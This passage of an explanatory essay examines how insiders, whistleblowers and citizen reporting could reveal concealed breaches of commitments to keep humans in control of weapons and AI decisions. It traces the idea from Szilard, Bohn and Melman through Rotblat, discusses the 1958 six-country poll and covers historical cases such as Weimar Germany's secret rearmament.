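# Insiders and whistleblowers as a way to detect hidden breaches of human-control commitments

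## Why would anyone rely on insiders to detect a breach of human control?

Governments and companies have promised that humans will control certain decisions, such as whether to fire a weapon, launch a nuclear strike or let an AI system act without approval. A human-control commitment is any treaty duty, law, policy or public promise that a human will make a given decision or be able to stop it. A hidden breach is a violation that the violator conceals and outsiders cannot readily observe. The verifier is the body, state or regulator that receives reports and judges whether a commitment was kept. Insiders are people whose work gives them knowledge of the activity, including staff, soldiers, officials, contractors and outside evaluators. Proposals to enlist insiders go back to 1946. Arms-control writers call the practice societal verification, meaning that citizens and professionals report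 on treaty compliance alongside technical inspection.

Suppose an armed drone's software finds possible targets and shows them to an operator, who must approve each strike. The air force that owns the drone then installs an update that makes it pick its own targets inside a marked area and attack them without approval. If the air force had promised that a human would approve every strike, it has broken that promise. But the airframe, warhead and operator's console haven't changed, and the operator may still have a working abort button. The people in a position to know are those who wrote, tested, authorised or installed the update, and perhaps the crews who fly with the drone.

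### What inspection from outside misses

Arms control developed its methods for large objects such as missile silos and enrichment plants, which stay in one place, take years to build and give off heat or traces of material. Satellites can photograph them and inspectors can count what is inside. A photograph of a crater does not show who decided on the strike, because that depends on a sequence of events in a computer and in an operator's mind. Anews (2026), in *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, notes that public information does not always establish how far humans took part in individual attacks, even as armed forces add autonomous functions to their systems.

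A site visit would reveal a little more. Inspectors who watched an operator approve ten simulated strikes would learn that the approval function worked in the version installed that day, but the crew could load a different version the next morning. To rule that out, the inspectors would need the source code, assurance that the same code runs on the weapons in the field, and a trustworthy record of every later change. Armed forces guard this information closely. The problem grows as more of the weapon becomes software. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the programs that combine sensor data, select targets and decide when to strike are now as much a part of the weapon system as the drone is.

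*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper without formal peer review, describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside AI chips, and two use devices attached to the chips to intercept their data traffic or measure physical signals such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews of personnel and national intelligence work. The paper lists satellite images only among the less robust supplements. The hardware layers still need substantial research, and the paper covers only the use of thousands of AI chips over several months. That scope fits the training of a large model but not the drone's update, which could run on a computer already on board, so the layers that rely on people matter most for a breach of that kind.

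Researchers disagree about how well those layers would work. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that whistleblower programmes and interviews "are likely to be effective", citing strong precedent and the wide range of claims these methods can check. Baker and colleagues agree about the precedent but rate the effectiveness as unclear, because it depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are. The difference may come partly from Scher and Thiergart's assumption that the governments concerned have substantial political will to cooperate. The more cautious rating is the safer starting point when dealing with a state that is determined to cheat.

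One reason to rely on insiders is that changes to military software leave a trail inside the organisation. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes Pentagon guidance, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. It also requires teams to record the AI models and versions they used. Reviewers and test engineers have access to those records, but outsiders don't.

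### The commitments as they stand in late 2026

No treaty is dedicated to autonomous weapons, and existing commitments differ a good deal in what they require and whom they bind.

The most detailed human-control commitment is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Designers must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is much weaker than a promise that someone will approve each strike. The directive's main requirement is that three senior officials approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and that three approve it again before it enters service. Some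 systems are exempt, including supervised defences that protect bases and ships against incoming attacks by engaging objects rather than people.

Under the directive, an American unit could lawfully field a drone that chooses its own targets. It would breach the directive if it turned a semi-autonomous drone into an autonomous one, outside the exempt uses, without the senior review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, so an engineer who sees the update may not know whether a waiver covers it. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a legislative text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and bills, would add to the US Code a duty to give notice of such waivers.

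The directive binds the department's own personnel, and the department can rewrite it. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. In June 2026, President Trump ordered another update within 90 days, and annual reviews after that, in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the deadline fell in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, so the directive's 2023 wording may no longer be in force.

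An outsider who wants to allege a breach has trouble establishing even what the rule is, because related rules have already changed out of public view. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 and did not publish. In it, the Pentagon foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas humans initiate them now. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine concerns future systems and the official was describing current practice.

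Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed at their meeting in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published statements to that effect. These political declarations create no treaty duty and no means of checking compliance.

The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the parties gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. According to *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026), nearly 100 states pushed for a binding treaty, while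 the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and any single state can block a proposal under the consensus rule. In the meantime, the general law of war applies. It requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, which is different from requiring a human to approve the strike.

AI companies publish their own limits, usually in usage policies that list what customers may not do with a model, or in safety frameworks that describe how the company will handle dangerous capabilities. A usage policy can bind customers through their contracts, but the company can amend what it has promised the public. Companies now have less room to set such limits for military customers. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend,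 or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also orders an end to contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), reads this as aimed at companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum does not use those words, but a supplier that cannot switch off its system has no technical means of enforcing its published limits.

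### Whistleblowers, leakers, defectors, spies and interviewees

Information can leave an organisation in several ways, which differ in what the verifier learns and what happens to the person who discloses it. A whistleblower is an insider who deliberately reports suspected wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, such as an inspector general, a regulator or a treaty body. A leaker gives confidential material to the press or the public without permission, whatever the motive. Leakers are also whistleblowers if they mean to expose wrongdoing and use a newspaper to reach someone who can act on it. A defector leaves for another state and takes knowledge along. A spy works secretly for a foreign service, usually while staying in post, and follows that service's priorities, which may have nothing to do with a breach.

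Interviewing employees differs from all of these because the verifier approaches the insider. A recent American survey, though it involved no treaty, shows that asking officials can produce information that satellites could not. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different Pentagon AI project. As KJZZ reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said that their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously once it was in use. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, some were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a memo that lacks the force of an instruction, so the survey did not expose a hidden breach.

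An insider's account seldom settles a case by itself. It can help detect a breach by giving the verifier good reason to suspect one and showing where to look. Proving the breach takes evidence, such as a copy of the software, test logs or a signed order, that would convince others, including states that would rather not be convinced. A tip can lead to that evidence by giving the verifier grounds to demand access. Baker and colleagues point out that a state in breach might refuse, but that a treaty can treat the refusal as a violation in itself and presume that the state is hiding something, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

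### Six steps from knowledge to action

For an insider's knowledge to have any effect, six things have to happen in order.

1. Someone knows. At least one person has seen enough of the change, despite compartmentalisation, the practice of dividing work so that each person knows only the part they need.
2. That person recognises a breach. The engineer who removes the approval step has to know that a commitment required it and that no waiver applies.
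3. The person decides to report, in spite of loyalty, doubt and the fear of retaliation such as dismissal or prosecution.
4. The report reaches a recipient who has the authority to deal with it.
5. The recipient believes it, at least enough to look further.
6. The report leads to action: an inspection, a public finding, a penalty, or the removal of the update.

Let p₁ be the chance of the first step, p₂ the chance of the second given that the first has happened, and so on, each conditional on all the steps before it. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is then

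P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆.

No factor can exceed 1, so P cannot exceed the smallest factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five steps each have a 0.9 chance of success and the decision to report has a 0.1 chance. P is then about 0.06. Making the other five steps certain would raise P only to 0.10, while doubling the chance of reporting to 0.2 would raise it to about 0.12. Even if all six steps had a 0.9 chance, P would be only about 0.53.

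Even if half of all engineers would report a breach, the conditional probability p₃ may not be one half, because a government that plans a breach will choose the people who know about it for their loyalty. Additional witnesses also help more at some steps than at others. Ten people who know give ten chances that somebody recognises the breach and speaks, but all ten may report to the same office. If that office distrusts such reports or lacks the power to act, the extra witnesses do not raise the ceiling at the fifth or sixth step.

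Deterrence also depends on P, but indirectly, through the violator's own estimate of it. A violator who weighs gains against losses will hold back if that estimate multiplied by the loss from exposure is greater than the gain from the breach. With an estimate of 0.06, the loss would have to be about 17 times the gain. The estimate can be far too high or too low. Officials who overestimate their staff's willingness to report may hold back even if nobody would have reported them, while an effective reporting channel won't deter officials who don't know it exists.

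## How did the idea of scientists and citizens reporting treaty breaches develop?

The idea began among the scientists who had built the atomic bomb. On 22 September 1945, less than seven weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, the physicist Leo Szilard (1945) told a conference at the University of Chicago that "purely mechanical gadgets like inspection" could not deal with the new situation. He wanted every country to guarantee immunity to scientists and engineers who reported violations of an agreement on atomic energy. Scientists and engineers could ask to be placed outside their own government's jurisdiction, and governments would revoke the parts of their espionage laws that protected scientific and technical secrets. Szilard thought countries could not make this change step by step, just as a traveller must jump a brook because someone who tries to wade through is likely to get cold feet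 and turn back.

*Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* (2023), the report of a workshop at Princeton University, traces the idea to Szilard's essay "Can We Avert an Arms Race by an Inspection System?", published the following year in *One World or None*, a collection of essays on the bomb. According to a review in Time's *Science* section, he believed that international inspection could prevent the production of atomic bombs. But in Chicago he had said that there was no reasonable assurance against violations unless scientists could report them safely.

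In his speech, Szilard proposed protecting people who already wanted to report breaches. He did not propose a duty to report, and he did not say who would receive and check the reports.

### A legal duty to report

Two Americans, Lewis Bohn and Seymour Melman, took up these questions independently in the late 1950s, as Barry Portnoy recounts in his reassessment of their proposals, *Arms Control Procedure* (1971). Bohn named the approach in *Psychological inspection* (1960), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. The paper describes a search for violations "in people, not in places", focused on people at various levels who know of a violation. Bohn meant this search to supplement physical inspection.

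The physicist Joseph Rotblat (1993), in *Societal Verification*, quotes a passage in which Bohn also asks that the treaty oblige every government to pass two criminal laws. One would punish anyone who violated the agreement. The other would punish anyone who kept knowledge of a violation secret from the international control agency, so an engineer who stayed silent about a secret bomb factory would be committing a crime in his own country. Governments would also have to publicise these laws, and failing to do so would count as a major violation of the treaty.

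The lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn wrote a similar duty into *World Peace Through World Law*, their plan for a revised United Nations Charter. In the articles that Rotblat reproduces, any person with information about a violation "shall immediately report" it to a UN Inspection Service. The General Assembly would make rules for rewards and for asylum, which would extend to the informant's family. No nation could penalise an informant "directly, or indirectly", wording broad enough to cover dismissal as well as prosecution.

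Melman (1958), in *Inspection for Disarmament*, gave the fullest argument for why such a system might work. His research group at Columbia University had asked what inspectors could detect if all the major powers agreed to disarm. Melman estimated that devastating one of the world's larger countries would take 200 to 400 large missiles, and that building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of work. He concluded that a government could hide much of this work from inspectors who looked only at materials and machines, as Germany had done in the 1920s according to a study by Emil Gumbel in the same volume. But the government would still need the workers, and "defection by even one man" would reveal the programme.

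Melman called his remedy "inspection by the people". Citizens of every participating country would have an explicit duty to report violations to an international inspectorate. The inspectorate would receive broadcasting time and newspaper space to explain what suspicious work looks like, such as machining parts to the tolerances of a precision gyroscope or making military components in a university workshop. People would send their reports by ordinary post. The inspectorate would constantly mail itself test letters from all over the country to detect interference, which a lost or opened letter would signal. It would automatically protect anyone who reported, which could include helping them move abroad.

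The argument depends on how many people know about the breach. If 5,000 workers know about a secret missile programme and each has one chance in a thousand of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is above 99 per cent. If only six people know, the chance is below 1 per cent. Melman asked three "evasion teams" to devise ways of cheating his inspection system, and he noted that as few as six men could operate some of the weapons one team proposed. That team thought the best time for a state to hide weapons was while the system was still being set up, and Melman agreed. He also saw that many American workers made parts without knowing what they were for. The number of people who would know about a forbidden update to a drone's software is closer to six than to 5,000.

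### What the 1958 poll measured

All these schemes depend on ordinary people being willing to inform on their own side. William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia, tested that willingness with a poll in six countries, which Melman published in the same book. George Gallup's American institute and its affiliates interviewed people in five of the countries between 7 and 13 March 1958, and the newspaper Yomiuri did so in Japan later that month. The poll covered 3,629 people.

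Evan's first question was whether people would favour a worldwide organisation that used regular inspections to make sure no nation made atom bombs, hydrogen bombs or missiles. The second was whether, if such an organisation existed, they would favour "making it each person's duty to report any attempt" to make these weapons secretly. The third was whether they would report to the organisation's office in their country if they knew that "someone in (name of country) was attempting to secretly make forbidden weapons".

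| Country | People interviewed | Favour inspection (%) | Favour a duty to report (%) | Would report (%) | Yes to all three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,610 | 70 | 73 | 80 | 56 |
| Great Britain | 1,000 | 72 | 54 | 50 | 44 |
| France | 287 | 85 | 74 | 63 | 57 |
| West Germany | 282 | 92 | 86 | 73 | 71 |
| India | 250 | 78 | 71 | 63 | 60 |
| Japan | 200 | 91 | 80 | 83 | 72 |

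Evan had expected support to fall from each question to the next, because each demanded more of the respondent. It did fall in Britain, France, West Germany and India, but it rose in the United States. Americans who opposed inspection often said that the Russians couldn't be trusted, while those who would report a violation tended to say that citizens should obey the law. In every country, people who worried more about nuclear war were more willing to report violations.

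Later writers have relied most on the result for scientists and engineers, the people most likely to recognise a violation. Of these, 84 per cent said they would report one, against 69 per cent of everyone else. Rotblat considered the difference significant and called scientists and engineers the key group for citizen reporting. But there were only 51 of them across all six countries, so the 84 per cent has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points either way. Evan also pooled the countries for this comparison, so nationality could explain much of the gap. Overall, 80 per cent of American respondents and 83 per cent of Japanese respondents said they would report a violation. If most of the 51 came from those two countries, their answers barely differed from those of their compatriots.

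Rotblat was also wrong to say that men and women answered alike. Evan found similar answers only in the United States and Britain. In India, 69 per cent of men but 44 per cent of women said they would report, though the Indian sample included just 61 women.

These answers may tell a verifier little about what an engineer would do after discovering his own government's secret. Portnoy thought the third question was poorly designed because it was unclear how many people took "someone" to include their own government. A respondent who pictured a criminal gang was agreeing to something most people would do anyway. The question also described an easy case, in which the respondent knew for certain and could report to an office open in the country. It left out the risks of going to prison, losing a job and harming colleagues.

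Evan himself cautioned that people's answers might not predict what they would do, because they probably held weak opinions about such a novel and hypothetical proposal. But he also pointed to a general commitment to peace and to the finding that public opinion tends to move in favour of a law once it has passed. Melman argued that clandestine work would face massive opposition if even half of those in favour acted on their words, but the poll gives no basis for assuming half rather than a much smaller share.

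Respect for the law could also discourage reporting. During a real breach, a citizen who would report "because it's the law" would also be subject to laws against revealing military secrets, which the government might be enforcing. Bohn's clause would remove this conflict on paper, but a state already violating the treaty might not honour the clause either.

Evan put the same questions to 76 members of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation that stressed patriotism and military strength, and 59 per cent said they would report. He took this to mean that many respondents fell back on familiar ideas, such as doing one's legal duty, and didn't see themselves as choosing between their country and an international body. That reading seems right for the poll as a whole. Majorities in five democracies and half the people in a sixth accepted the principle of reporting, but the poll didn't measure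 p₃, the chance that a particular person decides to speak when speaking is dangerous. Portnoy mentions a Norwegian survey of 1964 with similar results, but Norway was also a democracy, and nobody had comparable figures for the Soviet Union. Melman himself expected that inspectors there would have to work almost entirely without the population's help.

### Szilard's million dollars and the hidden-bomb game

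Szilard (1961) returned to the problem in *On Disarmament*, a paper for the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from East and West discussed disarmament. He doubted that even a virtually unlimited number of foreign inspectors could find bombs that the Soviet government wanted to hide. But he expected states to cooperate because any great power could withdraw from a disarmament treaty, so those that wanted it to last would have to convince the others that they weren't cheating.

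In his scheme, the American president would go on television and admit that violations might occur. He would describe them in advance as the work of overzealous subordinate agencies, and tell citizens they had a patriotic duty to find such violations and report them to an International Control Commission. Anyone who disclosed a major violation would receive a million dollars, free of income tax, and could take the money abroad and live in luxury.

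The accused government would pay the award, but accounts differ on whether it could get the money back. In *On Disarmament*, the million dollars comes from the President's Contingency Fund, and Szilard mentions no refund. Rotblat, citing Szilard's book *The Voice of the Dolphins*, writes that the informant would have to return the money if the information proved invalid.

That arrangement works if the leaders are honest and some of their subordinates are not. If the president ordered the violation, the informant would have to ask him for the prize. Portnoy found it hard to see how anyone could deliver a reward, or protect an informant's right to travel, against the will of a hostile government. Szilard had considered the danger. Portnoy credited him with a plan for offices where an informant could bring his family, make a statement and receive asylum, but the family would still have to get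 from the office to another country.

Two other defects troubled Szilard more. If nobody had hidden any bombs, people would tire of looking for them. Soviet citizens would also find it hard to believe that an agency had acted against the government's orders. He therefore proposed what he called a game.

The American government would appoint committees of three to seven people and have each committee hide a real bomb or rocket. The committees could lie, cheat and threaten to keep the place secret, and their members would earn a yearly bonus equal to their salary for as long as the weapon stayed hidden. Each committee would write down what it had done, and the government would deposit this record with the Control Commission in a sealed, numbered envelope, mixed in with envelopes of blank paper. Citizens would hunt for the weapons and collect a substantial reward for each one they reported.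 After every find, the government would give the number of the matching envelope. If it couldn't, no committee had hidden the weapon and the government had broken the treaty. From time to time, other countries could open perhaps fifty envelopes at random and count how many described a hidden weapon. Repeated checks would let them estimate how long a bomb could stay hidden in America.

This scheme would measure people's actual behavior, whereas Evan had only asked them what they would do. It might also have spared them a conflict of loyalties, since someone who found a rocket in a barn could assume it was part of the game. A verifier could in principle test the reporting of software breaches the same way, by planting forbidden changes and timing how long people took to report them.

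The weak point is Szilard's assumption that a government could hide a forbidden weapon no better than the committees hid theirs. A government that was really cheating could assign its most loyal people and carry out threats that a committee could only make.

Szilard also believed that the Soviet Union might agree to some form of reporting by citizens. In September 1960 a scientist asked the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, whether he would let the whole population act as an inspection force. According to a newspaper report that Portnoy quotes, Khrushchev solemnly accepted and said he was ready to sign such a proposal at any time. Szilard discussed the idea with Khrushchev on 5 October and with others in Moscow that December. He came away convinced that the Soviet government would seriously consider it, but he hadn't settled whether the government could make its citizens feel safe enough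 to report. No disarmament treaty was close to being signed, so Khrushchev's offer committed him to little.

### Why governments lost interest

In 1971, Portnoy wrote that politicians and academics had almost completely ignored the idea since its first success. He pointed to a 1968 book that was meant to examine every verification procedure discussed in disarmament negotiations since the Second World War but never mentioned inspection by the people.

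Rotblat gives a political explanation: the proposals belonged to plans for general and complete disarmament, which lost support as the Cold War intensified and the standing of the United Nations declined. The organisers of the Princeton workshop also cite American fears of spying and the new technology that states were developing in secret, including high-altitude aircraft, planes that sampled the air for traces of nuclear activity, and later satellites. These explanations are compatible, and the technology probably made the political problem easier to avoid. A government that could photograph its rival's missile sites from above could verify a limit on them without asking anyone to inform and without exposing its secrets to its own citizens.

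Portnoy's main example was missiles with several warheads, each of which could strike a separate target. The United States was beginning to deploy them, and a satellite photograph could not show whether a missile carried one warhead or more. An inspector would have to stand within a few feet of the missile, and its owner might change the warheads before or after the visit. The drone update poses a similar problem. Portnoy suggested that Washington and Moscow use popular reporting as extra assurance for a ban on these missiles. The main assurance on the Soviet side would come from a ban on flight tests, which each country could monitor from outside.

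### Portnoy's four conditions and the problem of false reports

Portnoy reduced the earlier schemes to four requirements: enough people must be willing to report, they must have a secure way to reach the authority, they must be likely to learn of a violation and recognise it as one, and the authority must be able to find out whether a report is true. These cover most of the six steps from knowledge to action, but there is no separate requirement for the last step, acting on the report.

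He thought willingness to report was the hardest to secure, and he doubted that a legal duty would be enough. He argued that people who face contradictory orders from their government usually do nothing, especially if changed circumstances seem to justify the violation. He had more confidence in persuading them that the treaty served their country and their own safety.

Portnoy was more optimistic about communication. Bohn had proposed telephone offices that could take anonymous calls despite wiretapping, and the Norwegian researcher Johan Galtung wanted a free radio transmitter in every household, tuned to the international authority. Portnoy thought such devices intruded on sovereignty more than necessary and preferred Melman's proposal to use the post, with test letters. He would even have let each government veto what the authority told its people to make the plan more acceptable, although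 a government could then have blocked messages explaining how to recognise its own violation.

He thought the type of treaty affected whether people would know of a violation. If the two superpowers froze their forces at well over a thousand launchers each, neither could gain a decisive advantage without involving many thousands of citizens. But if they abolished nuclear weapons altogether, "a small cabal of scientists and politicians" might put together three or four suitcase-sized warheads.

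Earlier advocates had mentioned the danger of false reports without offering a solution. Honest mistakes could overwhelm the authority, and a state planning a violation could deliberately flood it with false reports. Portnoy looked for a model in the European Commission of Human Rights, which had received more than 4,600 applications from individuals since 1953. It had rejected about 95 per cent of them without asking the accused government for comments, and only about 18 cases had gone to a higher body.

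Portnoy's own procedure had three stages. The authority would pass each report to the accused state's rival, which would compare it with its own intelligence. He hoped the rival would dismiss most reports. If serious grounds remained, the accused state would have to explain itself, with documents or an on-site inspection where necessary. Sanctions would follow if it could neither refute the charge nor correct the violation. One objection is that this procedure gives a state's military information to its adversary and lets the adversary judge that state's conduct. Portnoy answered that both sides would want to preserve a treaty they had freely signed, but conceded that international politics doesn't regularly follow such logic. He recommended using popular reporting only as a supplement to conventional methods at first.

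### Rotblat's revival after the Cold War

The idea returned with the end of the Cold War. In 1992, Rotblat, who had worked on the wartime bomb project and co-founded Pugwash, introduced the term "societal verification" for it. Inspectors had recently discovered that Iraq had carried on undeclared nuclear work for years, largely outside the reach of routine inspections.

Rotblat was writing about a treaty to eliminate all nuclear weapons. He thought states would accept verification that was 90 to 95 per cent effective for other weapons, but would want near certainty for nuclear weapons, because a few hidden bombs could let their owner blackmail the world. He believed technology alone would not provide that certainty, so the treaty should include a clause obliging every member to make reporting breaches a right and a duty under its national law.

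He disagreed with his predecessors about rewards. He thought a reward might sometimes help but could also encourage false reports, and he wanted people to act from moral obligation. To deal with hoaxes, he suggested that the authority ignore anonymous reports, check the good faith of anyone who came forward, and perhaps punish deliberate lies. These rules would reduce false reports, but they would also exclude people who had true information and were afraid to give their names. Bohn's telephone offices would have served those people. A verifier has to decide whether it would be worse to receive false reports or to miss true ones, and in a dictatorship, losing frightened witnesses could badly weaken detection.

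Rotblat's most original suggestion, which relied less on individual courage, was that organisations of scientists keep registers of specialists and note when someone changed jobs or stopped publishing. They would also watch for institutes that hired more young engineers than their declared work required, or bought unusual quantities of certain equipment. Such signs can reveal a new weapons programme that has to recruit people from elsewhere. They would be much less useful if a team changed the software of a weapon it already maintained, since nobody would change jobs or stop publishing.

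Rotblat's case for citizen reporting conflicts with Portnoy's on a central point. Rotblat argued that the method suits nuclear weapons particularly well, because maintaining a hidden arsenal or preparing to build one takes many specialists and complex facilities. Portnoy thought a total ban was the kind of treaty that a small group could evade. Rotblat's argument is stronger for new production, but Portnoy's is more plausible for warheads that a state already owns and doesn't declare, and it agrees with what Melman's evasion team had found.

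Rotblat knew that citizen reporting was generally expected to fail in dictatorships, and he took Iraq under Saddam Hussein as his test case. He argued that if Iraq refused to sign the treaty, other states would treat the refusal as an admission and impose sanctions. If it signed, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory, and a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. This argument explains how an Iraqi scientist might reach the authority, but not why he would take the risk. Rotblat expected the motive to come from social conscience, which he thought some scientists in any country would have, and from the slow growth of what he called a loyalty to mankind.

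### From insiders to outside analysts

Rotblat wanted to try the clause in every new treaty to see whether governments would accept it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 countries agreed on at the United Nations in 2017, was a good opportunity. According to the Princeton physicist Zia Mian, states without nuclear weapons led the effort, over the opposition of those that had them. Mian and two colleagues proposed a "Rotblat clause" that set out mechanisms for societal verification and protection for those who reported, but the negotiators did not agree to it. The negotiating countries were among the most committed to disarmament, and most had no arsenal to hide, so governments that do have something to hide are unlikely to be more welcoming.

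By then the meaning of "societal verification" had begun to change. A 2014 report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, redefined the term to centre on the analysis of public data, including social media and commercial satellite images. The 2023 Princeton workshop took the same direction. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* distinguishes two models in Rotblat's work, whistleblowing by insiders and reporting by citizens outside the nuclear complex, and its account of present practice is mostly about outsiders.

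The workshop's organisers trace that practice to the 1980s, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, began publishing detailed handbooks on nuclear arsenals. In the 1990s the Federation of American Scientists used declassified and commercial satellite images to inform public debate about military arsenals. Unfounded American and British claims about Iraqi weapons then gave independent analysts another reason to check official statements. Today research groups in a handful of mostly Western countries search satellite images and the internet for suspicious nuclear activity and publish what they find.

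The organisers see only a loose resemblance between this work and what Rotblat had in mind. He wanted citizens to report on their own governments, at some risk to themselves. These analysts mostly study foreign governments, and someone in California who publishes a picture of a foreign enrichment plant does not need asylum. The organisers also worry that much of the work is drawn towards countries that American leaders already regard as a problem, because money, skills and media attention are concentrated in the United States and Western Europe. The companies that sell the images choose their customers, and governments are often the largest buyers.

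Relying on outside analysts instead of insiders has clear advantages for nuclear weapons, because reactors and enrichment plants are large and analysts can photograph them without permission from anyone inside. The drone update gives analysts nothing similar to photograph.

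## Have insiders exposed secret weapons programmes?

Insiders have exposed several secret weapons programmes, but usually only after many years, and often when foreign governments already knew some of the facts. The six cases compared here are German rearmament in the 1920s, the Soviet biological programme, Israel's nuclear arsenal, Soviet nerve agents, Iraq's banned weapons and Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. The Israeli arsenal and the Soviet nerve agents broke no treaty in force, so the people who revealed them did not expose a treaty breach.

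### Germany under the Treaty of Versailles

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and prohibited an air force and paramilitary organisations. The army, the Reichswehr, soon began to evade these limits. It kept illegal arms depots, supported paramilitary units and worked on military aircraft with Soviet help. Allied inspectors were in Germany for much of this time, from 1920 to 1927, and had a legal right to inspect.

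Emil Gumbel, a pacifist who had helped expose the evasion at the time, published a study of it in Melman's volume in 1958. He concluded that illegal production on such a scale needed the complicity of at least part of a government. Melman lists some of the methods the study revealed. Factories made arms alongside civilian goods, and workers hid weapon parts in hollow walls. Crates of arms travelled continually by rail from one station to another, so the freight system served as a moving warehouse.

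Some Germans opposed the rearmament, but many regarded anyone who helped the inspectors as a traitor. RealClearHistory's *Weimar's Secret Rearmament* (2018) attributes public support for evading the treaty to resentment of its one-sided limits and to the poverty that followed the great inflation. The inspectors offered cash for information about arms depots, according to *World War I Versailles Peace Treaty*, an amateur online history that relies heavily on Gumbel. Tanner (1992), in *From Versailles to Baghdad*, lists these rewards among the problems of carrying out the treaty. Informers also risked their lives, because members of the illegal units murdered people they considered traitors.

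Even so, the secret leaked repeatedly. In October 1926, dock workers at Stettin grew suspicious of three Soviet ships and insisted on seeing the cargo, which turned out to be about 350,000 grenades for the Reichswehr. The following year, the bankruptcy of a film company exposed a secret naval fund that had invested in it, and the defence minister resigned.

The best-known disclosure came in March 1929, when the weekly *Die Weltbühne* published an article by Walter Kreiser accusing the Reichswehr of building an illegal air force and collaborating with the Red Army. Kreiser designed aircraft and knew the industry, so he was an insider in a loose sense. The magazine's editor, Carl von Ossietzky, was a journalist.

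By then the Allies had little left to learn about German rearmament. Auckland Star's *Arms in Germany* (1925) carried a Reuter report that the inspectors had accused Germany of deception over the military training of young people and the secret possession of arms. Tscheu (2026), in *Law, Foreign Policy, and the Question of Anti-Republicanism*, finds that the Allied governments knew about most of the violations and tolerated them to some extent. The German Foreign Office worried more that the French and British public would read about rearmament and put pressure on their governments. The difficulty was at the last of the six steps from knowledge to action, because governments that had the information chose to do little with it.

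German courts treated such articles as treason. In 1923 the supreme court convicted the journalist Walter Oehme and ruled that the treaty bound the German state but not its citizens. It held that a citizen had to be loyal to his own country and that the interests of a foreign one were "of no concern to him". In 1928 the court tried two more pacifist journalists, Friedrich Küster and Berthold Jacob, and faulted them for publishing their allegations without first telling the authorities. Their lawyers answered that the defence ministry never responded to such reports, and the ministry's own minutes show that its minister accepted this had been a problem. The court considered the lawyers' argument irrelevant because neither man had tried telling the authorities.

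There were fewer convictions than critics claimed at the time. Tscheu cites a count of eleven convicted journalists, most with communist affiliations. They received an average of eighteen months in a fortress, the mildest form of imprisonment, where they could keep publishing, and frequent amnesties shortened their sentences. Tscheu concludes that the convictions did little to deter journalists in the long run. This may not hold for soldiers or armaments workers, who had jobs to lose and could face much harsher punishment for betraying a depot.

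In November 1931 the court sentenced Kreiser and Ossietzky to eighteen months each. The New York Evening Post observed that the judges had effectively confirmed the article's accusation. Ludwig Ebermayer, then Germany's chief prosecutor, had warned in 1922 that treason charges did more harm than reports about arms depots, because the charges suggested that the government had something to hide. But a prosecution is weak evidence that a report is true, since the court had also convicted Oehme, Küster and Jacob while declaring their reports false.

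Kreiser fled to France and published more about the case. Ossietzky went to prison in May 1932 and left under an amnesty that December. The Nazis arrested him two months later and sent him to a concentration camp. He won the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935 and died in 1938, still in custody. Rearmament continued throughout, and Hitler announced it in March 1935.

### The breach that tens of thousands of employees kept

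The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in March 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that administered the treaty, yet in 1974 it had set up an agency, Biopreparat, to violate it. Biopreparat employed between 30,000 and 40,000 people and looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Its institutes engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics, and its factories could switch from civilian products to weapons.

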